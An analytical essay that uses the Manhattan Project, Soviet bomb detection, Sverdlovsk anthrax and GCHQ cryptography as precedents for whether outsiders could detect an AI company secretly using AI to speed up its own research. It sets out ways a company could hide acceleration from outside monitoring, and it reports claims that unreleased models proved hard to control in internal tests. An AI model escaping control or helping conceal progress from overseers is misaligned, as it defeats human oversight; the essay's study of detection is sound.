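METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check that finding because the analysis behind it is missing.

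The company said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on X that this made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given a similar reason for not publishing information about compute or training, and added that some safety-related material could help malicious actors.

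Good evidence about speed often contains hints about methods, so a company with sound reasons to protect its methods will also have to withhold some evidence about its speed. Suppose a company published a breakdown showing that half of last year's improvement came from a new way of choosing training data. A competitor would not learn the technique, but it would know to put its best researchers on data selection.

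A company that wants to hide its speed for other motives, such as avoiding regulation, can give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the difference. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Full publication would have let others check the reasoning, but might not have produced a much more precise number.

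Like Anthropic, many AI developers keep such information to themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall is only rough evidence that the industry has become more secretive, because some of it may come from changes in the questions and in the companies covered. Still, by the researchers' standards, the average developer in 2025 disclosed less than half of what it could have.

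By November 2026, Anthropic had announced the acceleration. Outsiders had learned its approximate speed about a year after it began, with a margin of error that included both a modest improvement and a tripling, but they had not learned the methods behind it. The surprise of August 1945 is a precedent for a company that conceals the existence of its automated research, which Anthropic did not do. The bomb stockpile of the late 1940s is a closer match, since everyone knew that the United States was making bombs but very few people knew how quickly.

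## Physical traces of weapons programs and of AI acceleration

METR measured Anthropic's speed from inside the company. Everyone else has to work from traces, and the weapons programs left some famous ones, including radioactive dust over the Pacific, spotted photographic film and a gap in the physics journals. A signature is an observable trace that is more likely if a hidden activity is happening than if it is not. The likelihood ratio measures how strong it is:

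likelihood ratio = P(trace, if the activity is happening) ÷ P(trace, if it is not)

A trace's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if a company is secretly accelerating, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is not. An observer who finds the trace multiplies the odds of secret acceleration by this ratio. If the observer starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance, a trace with a ratio of 9 makes the odds even, and a trace with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A photograph of an enormous data center can be nearly conclusive evidence that the facility exists, but it barely changes the odds that the company is using it to speed up its own research, because a company with many customers would build one anyway.

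### The filter papers of September 1949

In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a financier who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, discovered that nobody in the government was watching for a Soviet bomb test. Experts thought a test could be detected by its tremor, its sound or its radioactive debris. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, doubted that debris would work, because he expected the particles from a high-altitude explosion to be too few and too small to find. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of the instrument company Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough to trap. American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 confirmed this.

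The Air Force already flew weather planes, converted B-29 bombers, over the North Pacific, downwind of the Soviet Union. It fitted them with holders for filter paper, which the crews changed every few hours without knowing why, according to a 1966 insiders' account by Northrup and Rock in the CIA's classified journal. Technicians checked the sheets for radioactivity, and a reading above 50 counts a minute set off an alert. On 3 September 1949, a sheet from a flight between Japan and Alaska registered 85. That sheet would not have set off an alert under the previous threshold of 100, which the Air Force had only recently lowered, but a second one from the same plane registered 153.

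This was the 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited declassified records of the case for the National Security Archive. An alert was therefore weak evidence of a nuclear test. Foreign Policy reports that on 9 September the director of the CIA could tell Truman only about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

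Chemical analysis provided much stronger evidence of a nuclear explosion. An explosion creates many radioactive isotopes at the same instant, and each decays at its own known rate. Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filter papers, separated out isotopes of barium, cerium, molybdenum and other elements, measured their decay and calculated when each had formed. If all the dates matched, the isotopes probably came from a bomb. A reactor accident would release isotopes that had built up over weeks or months, and natural radioactivity would not give a single recent date.

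Some invented numbers show the difference this made. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 1% chance that the Soviets had just tested a bomb. If an alert had a 90% chance of following a test and a 30% chance of occurring without one, its likelihood ratio was 3, and it raised the probability to only about 3%. If matching dates had a 90% chance of appearing after a test and a 0.1% chance otherwise, their likelihood ratio was 900, and they then raised the probability from 3% to about 96%.

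Independent measurements then reduced the chance of a laboratory error. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Los Alamos analysed some of the material separately, and British planes found more of it north of Scotland. The US Navy had set up clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, to collect rain. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes how they and other Navy scientists added a chemical to the rainwater to make fine particles clump and sink, then tested the sludge. They dated the explosion to no earlier than 24 August. Analysts used weather records to trace the debris back to Soviet territory, and its composition pointed to a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell.

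The system could detect an explosion, but not the years of work that led to one. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, mentions official figures for 1951 that put the project's workforce at over 600,000, most of them in mining and construction (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018)). Before the test, the United States had detected only fragments of this work. CIA agents had learned, for example, that a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was making distilled calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal. Burr writes that the CIA office responsible for the estimates failed to consider this, and was still giving 1953 as the most likely date for a first test three days before Truman's announcement.

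### Spotted film and missing papers

The first American bomb test, Trinity in New Mexico, also left a trace more than a thousand miles away, when its fallout reached the river water used by an Indiana mill that made packaging for Kodak. Kodak had learned before the war that recycled cardboard could contain radioactive material from the radium industry, according to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, so it had the mill use carefully selected raw materials. Shortly after Hiroshima, the company found spots on its film anyway. J. H. Webb, a Kodak employee, found that the cardboard gave off beta radiation but no alpha radiation, which ruled out radium and other natural sources. The radioactivity halved about every 30 days, matching cerium-141, a product of nuclear fission. Webb concluded that it had come from a nuclear explosion in the United States.

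Kodak had an unusually good baseline. A company that bought ordinary cardboard might have blamed radium for the spots, but Kodak had already tried to rule that out. Even so, Kodak noticed the spots too late to matter, after Truman had announced the bomb. Webb then waited until 1949 to publish the finding because it was sensitive.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, found a different kind of trace in missing publications. While serving in the air force during the war, he kept looking for new research on uranium and noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published it, had stopped. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry that uses another spelling of his name, he concluded that other countries had made the subject secret and were working on an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, and to Stalin.

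Other countries were working on a bomb by then, but Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, say that papers on atomic subjects had disappeared earlier, from the end of 1940. Scientists at first restricted publication themselves. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a group that tried in spring 1939 to limit knowledge of chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to cooperate, so publication continued for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed.

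According to Holloway, President Franklin Roosevelt did not approve exploring a bomb until October 1941. For most of the previous year, the missing American papers were evidence that physicists thought a bomb might be possible, but not that their government was building one. Flyorov would have been wrong if he had concluded as early as January 1941 that the United States was building a bomb.

The Soviet leadership also had better evidence. By October 1941 a spy had sent Moscow a British report that judged a bomb feasible and estimated how much uranium it would need. Holloway says Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, apparently suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter.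 Flyorov's inference was clever, but it may not have affected Stalin's decision.

### Germ weapons in civilian buildings

A nuclear test can leave debris that almost nothing else produces. The Soviet germ-weapons program rarely left anything so distinctive, because much of its equipment had ordinary uses. Biopreparat ran institutes and factories that did real civilian work, including vaccine research. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a drying machine can turn either product into powder. Research on dangerous diseases requires sealed laboratories whether or not it is meant for weapons. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a plant that could produce anthrax for weapons shared a site with a civilian factory, and satellite photographs of the buildings could not show what was in the tanks.

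One accident did leave a visible trace, though outsiders took more than a decade to interpret it with confidence. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that belonged to the wider weapons program but not to Biopreparat. More than 60 people died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but outside scientists disagreed about the evidence.

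In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and began mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line. Bad meat could have caused an outbreak, but the cases would have been very unlikely to fall along the path of the wind on a particular day. The map therefore had a high likelihood ratio, like the matching dates of the isotopes in 1949. Outsiders could not make it until they could enter the city, and by then Yeltsin had acknowledged the program.

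### One gigawatt, two uses

AI data centers are hard to hide, like the bomb factories, and have several uses, like the germ-weapons plants. Nearly all the electricity that computer chips use turns into heat, which a data center must be able to remove. The nonprofit Epoch AI therefore estimates how much power a large site can use by finding its cooling equipment in satellite images and estimating how much heat that equipment can remove. A company would struggle to hide a big new site from this method, but acceleration is a change in what the machines do, which the method doesn't measure.

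Suppose a company has a single one-gigawatt site and uses 30% of the power for internal research and 70% for customers. If it raises the research share to 60%, the power for research doubles from 300 to 600 megawatts, which it might use to run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. On Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, its methods would improve about twice as fast.

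The site would look the same from above after the company switched its chips from serving customers to research, because it would not have added any buildings, chips or cooling fans. Its average power use could change slightly. If the chips draw 90% of their full power when used for research, but average 80% when serving customers, who are less active at night, the site's average consumption would rise from 830 to 860 megawatts. Hot weather could easily cause a similar increase, of less than 4%, by requiring extra cooling. A satellite image therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 for the switch to research.

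The electricity supplier might notice more, because customers tend to use AI during their working day, while research agents can run all night. A shift towards research could therefore shrink the nightly dip in power use. This is probably the best physical trace of the change in the example, but a company that offers cheap overnight processing, or gains customers in other time zones, would produce the same pattern. Hourly records are also normally private, and many AI companies rent machines in buildings they share with other firms, so even a complete record for a building might not show which firm used the power.

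### Fainter traces

Since the buildings reveal so little, outsiders look for clues in a company's products and behaviour. The most obvious clue is an unusually large improvement from one model to the next, but progress can speed up sharply without automated research. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Automated research is an unlikely cause, because even two years later Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and reward. The timing of the speedup is also uncertain. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete began rising faster too, but by only 40%, and not until October 2024.

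A company can also hide faster progress by releasing older models. Suppose its models have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale, and internal progress then doubles to 20. At the end of the year, the company could release its midyear model, which is 10 points better than the previous release, and keep a model 10 points better still for itself. The public trend would continue at the old rate. The company would lose sales by releasing older models, but no one could detect the acceleration from their scores.

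Outsiders could measure the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview only because Anthropic disclosed it. Some details of a new, larger class of model had leaked, but the scores came from Anthropic, which announced the model on 7 April 2026 without making it generally available. The scores were well above the trend on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. Anthropic's rate of improvement had risen by a factor of about 1.9 or more than 4, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the change. On 16 April the company announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. If Anthropic had announced only Opus 4.7, the public record would have shown no jump that spring.

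Even after the disclosure, the jump was weak evidence of AI acceleration. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this, but it did not publish details of the advance. Some outsiders suspected the company had simply used more computing power for training. METR later needed internal evidence, as well as the shape of this curve, to judge AI's share of the speedup.

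Another possible trace is computing capacity that customers do not account for. An outsider could estimate a company's total capacity from its data centers, estimate how much its customers use from its revenue and prices, and subtract. In the one-gigawatt example, the correct answer at first is 1,000 − 700, or 300 megawatts. Suppose the estimate of total capacity could be off by 20% (200 megawatts) and the estimate of customer use by 25% (175 megawatts). If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is

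√(200² + 175²) ≈ 266 megawatts

which is almost as large as the difference itself. Doubling the research share adds 300 megawatts, so the outsider would struggle to tell the change from an error. The missing capacity also has innocent uses, such as training a new model, serving people who do not pay, or standing by for busy periods.

Customers might complain of slower answers and tighter usage limits if the company cut the computing power that serves them from 700 to 400 megawatts, a 43% reduction. But if engineers found a way to serve the same requests with 43% less computing power, the company could move all the savings into research without customers noticing. Slow service also wouldn't prove that the company had moved computing power, because a product can slow down when it gains users faster than the company can install chips.

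Silence in the published literature, the clue Flyorov noticed, is weaker evidence of secret work in AI than it was in physics. Suppose a journal that had regularly published uranium papers had a 95% chance of stopping if governments had made the subject secret, and a 10% chance of stopping for innocent reasons. Its silence would be 9.5 times as likely with government secrecy as without it. AI companies already withhold many of their training methods for commercial reasons. If a company that is hiding acceleration has a 95% chance of publishing nothing important about its methods in a given year, and a company that isn't has an 80% chance, silence is only about 1.2 times as likely from the first company. An abrupt stop by a company that had been publishing its methods would be more suspicious, although a new competitor could also explain it.

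Hiring is even harder to interpret, because acceleration could raise or lower it. A company might recruit fewer junior programmers once AI can do their work, or more senior researchers to direct the new experiments. Budget cuts would also explain the first pattern, and ordinary growth the second. New staff can also speed up research without automation, so an outsider who read a burst of recruitment as a sign of automation might get the cause wrong even if the company was speeding up.

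Companies sometimes announce impressive results from a model that the public cannot use. Such an announcement can show an ability that the company's released models lack, so it is good evidence that something unreleased exists. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the company is progressing, because the company may have picked the best result from many attempts or used an extraordinary amount of computing power on a single problem. The practice also predates automated research. Epoch AI's database lists DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022) and Google's PaLM (2022) as unreleased models, although their makers reported their performance.

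Several weak traces can together provide substantial evidence if they are independent. Five traces that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 46%. But the traces an AI company leaves may well share an innocent cause. A commercial race could lead a company to train a larger model, publish less, change its hiring and advertise results early, without any help from automated researchers. Multiplying the five ratios would then count much the same evidence five times.

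### Counting the chips

A good reply is that outsiders don't need to know how a company uses its chips if they know how many it has. Only a few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, and large data centers take a long time to build. A company can't run more AI researchers than its chips can support, so outsiders who count the chips can put an upper limit on what it could be doing in secret.

General Groves hoped to use a scarce material in a similar way. Holloway recounts that Groves tried to keep the world's uranium in Western hands and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of uranium and thorium supplies worldwide. The Soviets had little uranium of their own at the time, but once they searched in earnest they found large deposits in eastern Germany and eventually got as much as they needed. Chips are a firmer basis for a limit because they have to be manufactured,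 in factories that are extremely difficult to build. Smuggled or unreported chips could still make the count wrong, but a large American company buying from a few suppliers would have trouble hiding enough of them to change it much.

A limit on chips helps rule out the most extreme suspicions. If a company has only ten megawatts of computing power, outsiders can dismiss a rumour that it is secretly running as many AI researchers as a company with a gigawatt, unless its software is vastly more efficient. Chips also limit the experiments that researchers can run, which matters more if the bottleneck in research is experiments rather than ideas or programming.

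A company that already has a great deal of computing power, however, could still speed up its research substantially within this limit. The company in the example could in principle give up all its customers and move from 300 to 1,000 megawatts of research. On Cotra's assumption, and with AI researchers and experiments growing in proportion, its methods could improve up to 3.3 times as fast without new chips. Outsiders could lower their estimate of this maximum if the company's revenue showed that it was still serving most of its customers, but more efficient software would raise the maximum again. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can support twice as many. Someone who had counted every chip would know that research was using at most 1,000 megawatts, but would need the company's records of which jobs ran on which machines to tell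 whether it was using 300 or 600.

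## Keeping secrets when researchers can leave

Employees can see many of the records that outsiders can't, so a company that wanted to hide a speedup would depend on their silence. The Manhattan Project is the usual evidence that a very large workforce can keep a secret.

### How half a million people kept the secret

The Manhattan Project kept its secret even though many of its workers left. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak, but Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about half a million did so over the course of the war. Monthly turnover among construction workers averaged 20% at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. People quit because they were ill, had found other jobs or disliked the living conditions.

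Most of the people who left had little to tell. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes the rules that kept them ignorant. People could have only the classified information their jobs required. Managers split up the blueprints of the plants, ordered equipment so that no supplier made and assembled an item in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Most workers did not know what their own plant made, and officials gave those at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation. General Groves called this system, compartmentalization, "the very heart of security", but many scientists complained that it slowed their research.

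Life magazine guessed in August 1945 that only a few dozen people had known the Manhattan Project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Grimes's formula gives a 70% chance of a fatal leak within three years if the whole workforce knew the secret, but about 1% if a thousand people did. If Life's guess was five times too low, the chance is still only about 6%.

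Remote sites and censorship also helped maintain secrecy. Los Alamos was isolated and under military control, and censors read its mail. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything revealing. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium, though it could not punish those who did.

On 13 March 1944 the Cleveland Press ran a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico by John Raper, a reporter who had been on vacation nearby. He named Los Alamos, identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge and repeated rumours of tremendous explosions. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that the site was less sealed than Raper thought. Thousands of local people had helped build it, and its staff shopped in Santa Fe. Isolation had failed to hide the laboratory, but the townspeople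 still did not know its purpose. The local guesses that Raper collected included poison gas and a beam that stopped aircraft engines. The Office of Censorship then stopped Time magazine from publishing a related story.

Wartime law gave the government unusual power over people it distrusted. When investigators found employees of the Berkeley laboratory passing information to the Soviets, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and put them in harmless posts where it could watch them. Such treatment was rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that most leaks seem to have been accidental, and that offenders usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. According to the project's official history, people protected information mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers,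 but neither patriotism nor the law stopped the Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

Even a senior scientist could leave Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Condon left after a month, complaining that the security policy depressed him, and decided he would be more useful back at Westinghouse's research laboratories. There was no competing American bomb project for him to join.

### Where AI researchers go

AI researchers do have competitors to join. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by Zeki Data of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, an average of about 2,100 per company. That is one-sixtieth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but these people do the research themselves, and many can probably tell whether it is speeding up. An AI company may therefore have as many people who could reveal its secret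 as the Manhattan Project had.

Of the people in these jobs who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, three in five joined one of three competitors: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

The law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes such moves easier. The state's *Business and Professions Code § 16600* voids almost all non-competes, contract terms that bar an employee from working for a competitor. *SB699*, enacted in 2023, makes these terms unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. Trade-secret law still forbids a departing researcher to take code or confidential documents, but the researcher will remember which approaches failed. DeepMind's London staff have less freedom, because English courts will enforce a non-compete that they consider reasonable.

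Companies lose researchers at very different rates. In 2025, according to Zeki, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. If a company's staff grows by a fraction g in a year and it hires R people for each departure, then

departures as a share of the starting staff = g ÷ (R − 1)

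This gives annual losses of about 21% for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic. The figures are rough, because the hiring ratios are for 2025 while the growth rates seem to be averages over several years. Anthropic, whose speedup METR measured, seems to lose relatively few researchers, so the argument from mobility is weaker for it than for the industry as a whole. But even a 7% loss from a staff of 1,000 would mean 70 informed people leaving each year.

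### Know-how, news and warnings

Researchers who change jobs can bring know-how to a competitor. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), such people bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, neither of which a competitor can get from papers or code. They also attract colleagues, and two researchers who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, soon followed him.

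A new employer can use a departing researcher's knowledge without publishing it, so a secret method could reach several competitors while the public knew nothing. That knowledge also becomes outdated, since someone who left six months ago can describe the methods used then but may not know that progress has since doubled in speed.

News can reach the press without anyone changing jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session that the company would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and two people familiar with the matter described his remarks to The Information (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati). Employees who could quickly find another job are probably more willing to talk, because they have less to lose.

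A company can also leak secrets by accident, as the Manhattan Project's workers often did. In March 2026, a data leak at Anthropic exposed drafts that described an unreleased model as the company's most powerful, The Decoder reported. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed. Outsiders could trust this more than a rumour because both the drafts and the confirmation came from the company.

Officials, unlike competitors and reporters, may be able to demand records or order a company to stop, but someone has to convince them there is a problem. *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that people would dismiss a researcher who announced that AI was massively speeding up research, because they have heard so much exaggeration about AI. A former employee may feel freer to give a warning but can no longer look up the evidence, and current employees who have it may fear for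 their jobs, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers dispute that account.

The freedom to leave may even reduce the number of warnings, because a worried researcher can resign instead of reporting the problem. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they thought it was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards, and started a competitor (Fortune, 2025).

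### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should keep their best models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

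Los Alamos had nothing comparable in 1944, when Raper could collect only guesses from people outside the fence. These sources knew about arguments inside the companies and disclosed them within weeks or months, while they were still going on, so it is hard to argue that AI companies can keep their staff from talking.

However, outsiders could check very little of it. The best public evidence of the models' ability was mathematical. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check these proofs, but checking the claim that the models are "difficult, if not impossible" to control in internal tests would require the test results or access to the models.

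The number of sources partly protects against a single person's mistake or grudge. But readers cannot know how many sources had tested the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. If ten people describe the same internal presentation, an error in it will appear in all ten accounts.

The sources' main claim is also about how good the models are, and a company could have a large private lead without any acceleration. Suppose its unreleased model is ahead of its public one by what used to be a year's progress. The company may have worked at the old pace and held the model back for a year, or worked twice as fast and held it back for six months. The model would be "far more powerful" in both cases. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know when each model was finished and how it scored.

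The companies' replies did not settle the matter. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security.

### If fewer people need to know

Automation could reverse this difference. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests that a very small team could direct the AI workers. If so, a company could keep the secret among fewer people than Groves could, without having to mislead anyone else about what they were working on.

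Telling fewer people could make a leak much less likely. If 2,000 people at a company know about a speedup, Grimes's highest estimate of how often people talk implies about a 32% chance that a leak will expose it within a year. If only 50 people know, the chance falls to about 1%. This assumes that people in the small group are as likely to talk as anyone else. They might be less likely to if they were chosen for their commitment to the project, or more likely to if what they saw alarmed them.

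A small group would still lose members. If each of the 50 had a 7% chance of leaving in a given year, the rough estimate above for Anthropic, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one left would be 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. For a group of ten, it would be about 52%. Each member would know much more than a typical researcher does now, so competitors would have good reason to recruit them. According to Axios, AI companies already place extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct automated research. Automation might therefore reduce leaks to the press but make each departure to a competitor more damaging.

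Staff may also resist being shut out of the research. A reviewer of *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expected companies to respect their employees' preferences and to move too slowly to reorganise around AI workers. The post accepts both points as reasonable but gives them little weight if senior leaders are determined. Wartime workers accepted ignorance partly out of patriotism, but AI employees have no shared cause as strong. Some told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. But employees who think openness would help a reckless competitor might willingly keep a secret.

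By August 2026 the research staffs were still growing. Anthropic's has been growing by an average of 152% a year, which makes it about two and a half times as large after twelve months, even as Claude has taken on more of the research. This does not show how many of the newcomers understand the company's overall progress, but automation has evidently not yet reduced the number of people who might.

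A large company also needs people to serve its customers, pay its bills and run its data centers. They do not have to understand how it trains its models, just as workers at Oak Ridge ran a plant without knowing what it made. But the Oak Ridge workers had never known what they were making, whereas AI employees use their company's models and can compare each with the last. Most of Anthropic's employees get access to models before the public does, so they can see the improvement early. If a company stopped giving most employees its best models, fewer people would know how good those models were, but everyone else would have to work with weaker tools. The company would lose little by this if AI systems and a few dozen people could do all the important research, but it would lose a lot while it still needed hundreds of researchers.

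## How quickly hidden methods are rediscovered or copied

A company whose staff all stayed silent could still lose its lead, because competitors might find the same methods themselves or copy what they can see. Knowledge spreads from one organisation to another by four routes:

- Leak: an insider passes it on, or takes it along to a new job.
- Theft: a spy or hacker takes documents, code or the AI model itself.
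- Independent discovery: someone who has never seen the secret work has the same idea.
- Inference from a visible product: someone studies what the owner sells or demonstrates and works out how to match it.

Good security reduces leaks and theft, although Klaus Fuchs still managed to spy for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. A company can also stop outsiders from studying a product by not releasing it. Competitors may still have the same idea on their own, and all the company can do about that is avoid giving them hints.

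The Soviet bomb is a poor guide to the speed of independent discovery, because spies supplied so much of the design that nobody knows how long Soviet physicists would have needed alone. Secret cryptography is a closer precedent for AI because its secrets were ideas, nobody needed a large plant to develop them, and academics were free to work on the same problems.

### Public-key cryptography inside and outside GCHQ

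In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to manage all the keys they needed. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at GCHQ thought this was unavoidable, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. Ellis then came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The two speakers didn't need a shared key, because the receiver took part in the scrambling. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and in bed one night he proved in a few minutes that they could in principle.

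The proof, which Ellis wrote up in January 1970, relied on impossibly large tables. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) gave a practical method. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and announces their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone can do this, but only someone who knows the two primes has a practical way to reverse it.

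For example, a receiver who picks the primes 7 and 11 announces their product, 77. If the message is 2, the sender divides 2⁷⁷ by 77 and sends the remainder, 18. The receiver uses the two primes to work out the decoding powers, 3 and 5. Dividing 18³ by 11 leaves 2, and dividing 18⁵ by 7 also leaves 2. The only number below 77 that fits both results is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper could easily split 77 into 7 and 11, but splitting the product of two very large primes takes an impractical amount of work.

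Malcolm Williamson then found ways for two people to communicate securely by raising numbers to secret powers. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described one that took three transmissions. A simpler method lets them create a shared key. They agree openly on a number x, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends xᵃ and the other sends xᵇ, again keeping only remainders, and each can then calculate the key, xᵃᵇ. Williamson didn't write up the simpler method until August 1976, long after he thought of it.

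Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Yet they suggested the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published practically the same key exchange that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA in April 1977. Ellis points out that Cocks's method is a special case of RSA in which the sender always uses N as the power.

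| Idea | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simple key exchange | August 1976 (written up) | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

The three public-key gaps all end in the same burst of academic work, so they are not independent evidence. The shortest gap is also misleading because it starts from a paper that Williamson put off writing. A fairer summary of GCHQ's lead is 3 to 6.5 years.

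The fact that GCHQ was first stayed secret for much longer. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that in the early 1980s Diffie heard that the NSA's director had claimed his agency discovered public-key methods first. That claim has never been substantiated, and GCHQ did not publish its own papers until December 1997. Judged by that date, the secret seems to have lasted almost 28 years, but the basic idea was public after less than six and a half.

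These dates depend partly on GCHQ's word. Campbell reports that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, objected that GCHQ had released electronic versions of the papers but would not provide the originals. Diffie and other leading cryptographers still accepted the substance of GCHQ's claim.

### The sixteen-year secret in DES

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. This led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the technique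 secret, because publishing the design rules would have revealed it and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

An attacker who uses differential cryptanalysis has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. At each step, DES combines part of the message with part of the secret key, using an operation called XOR (written ⊕). If a and b are corresponding parts of the two messages and k is the key, then

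(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

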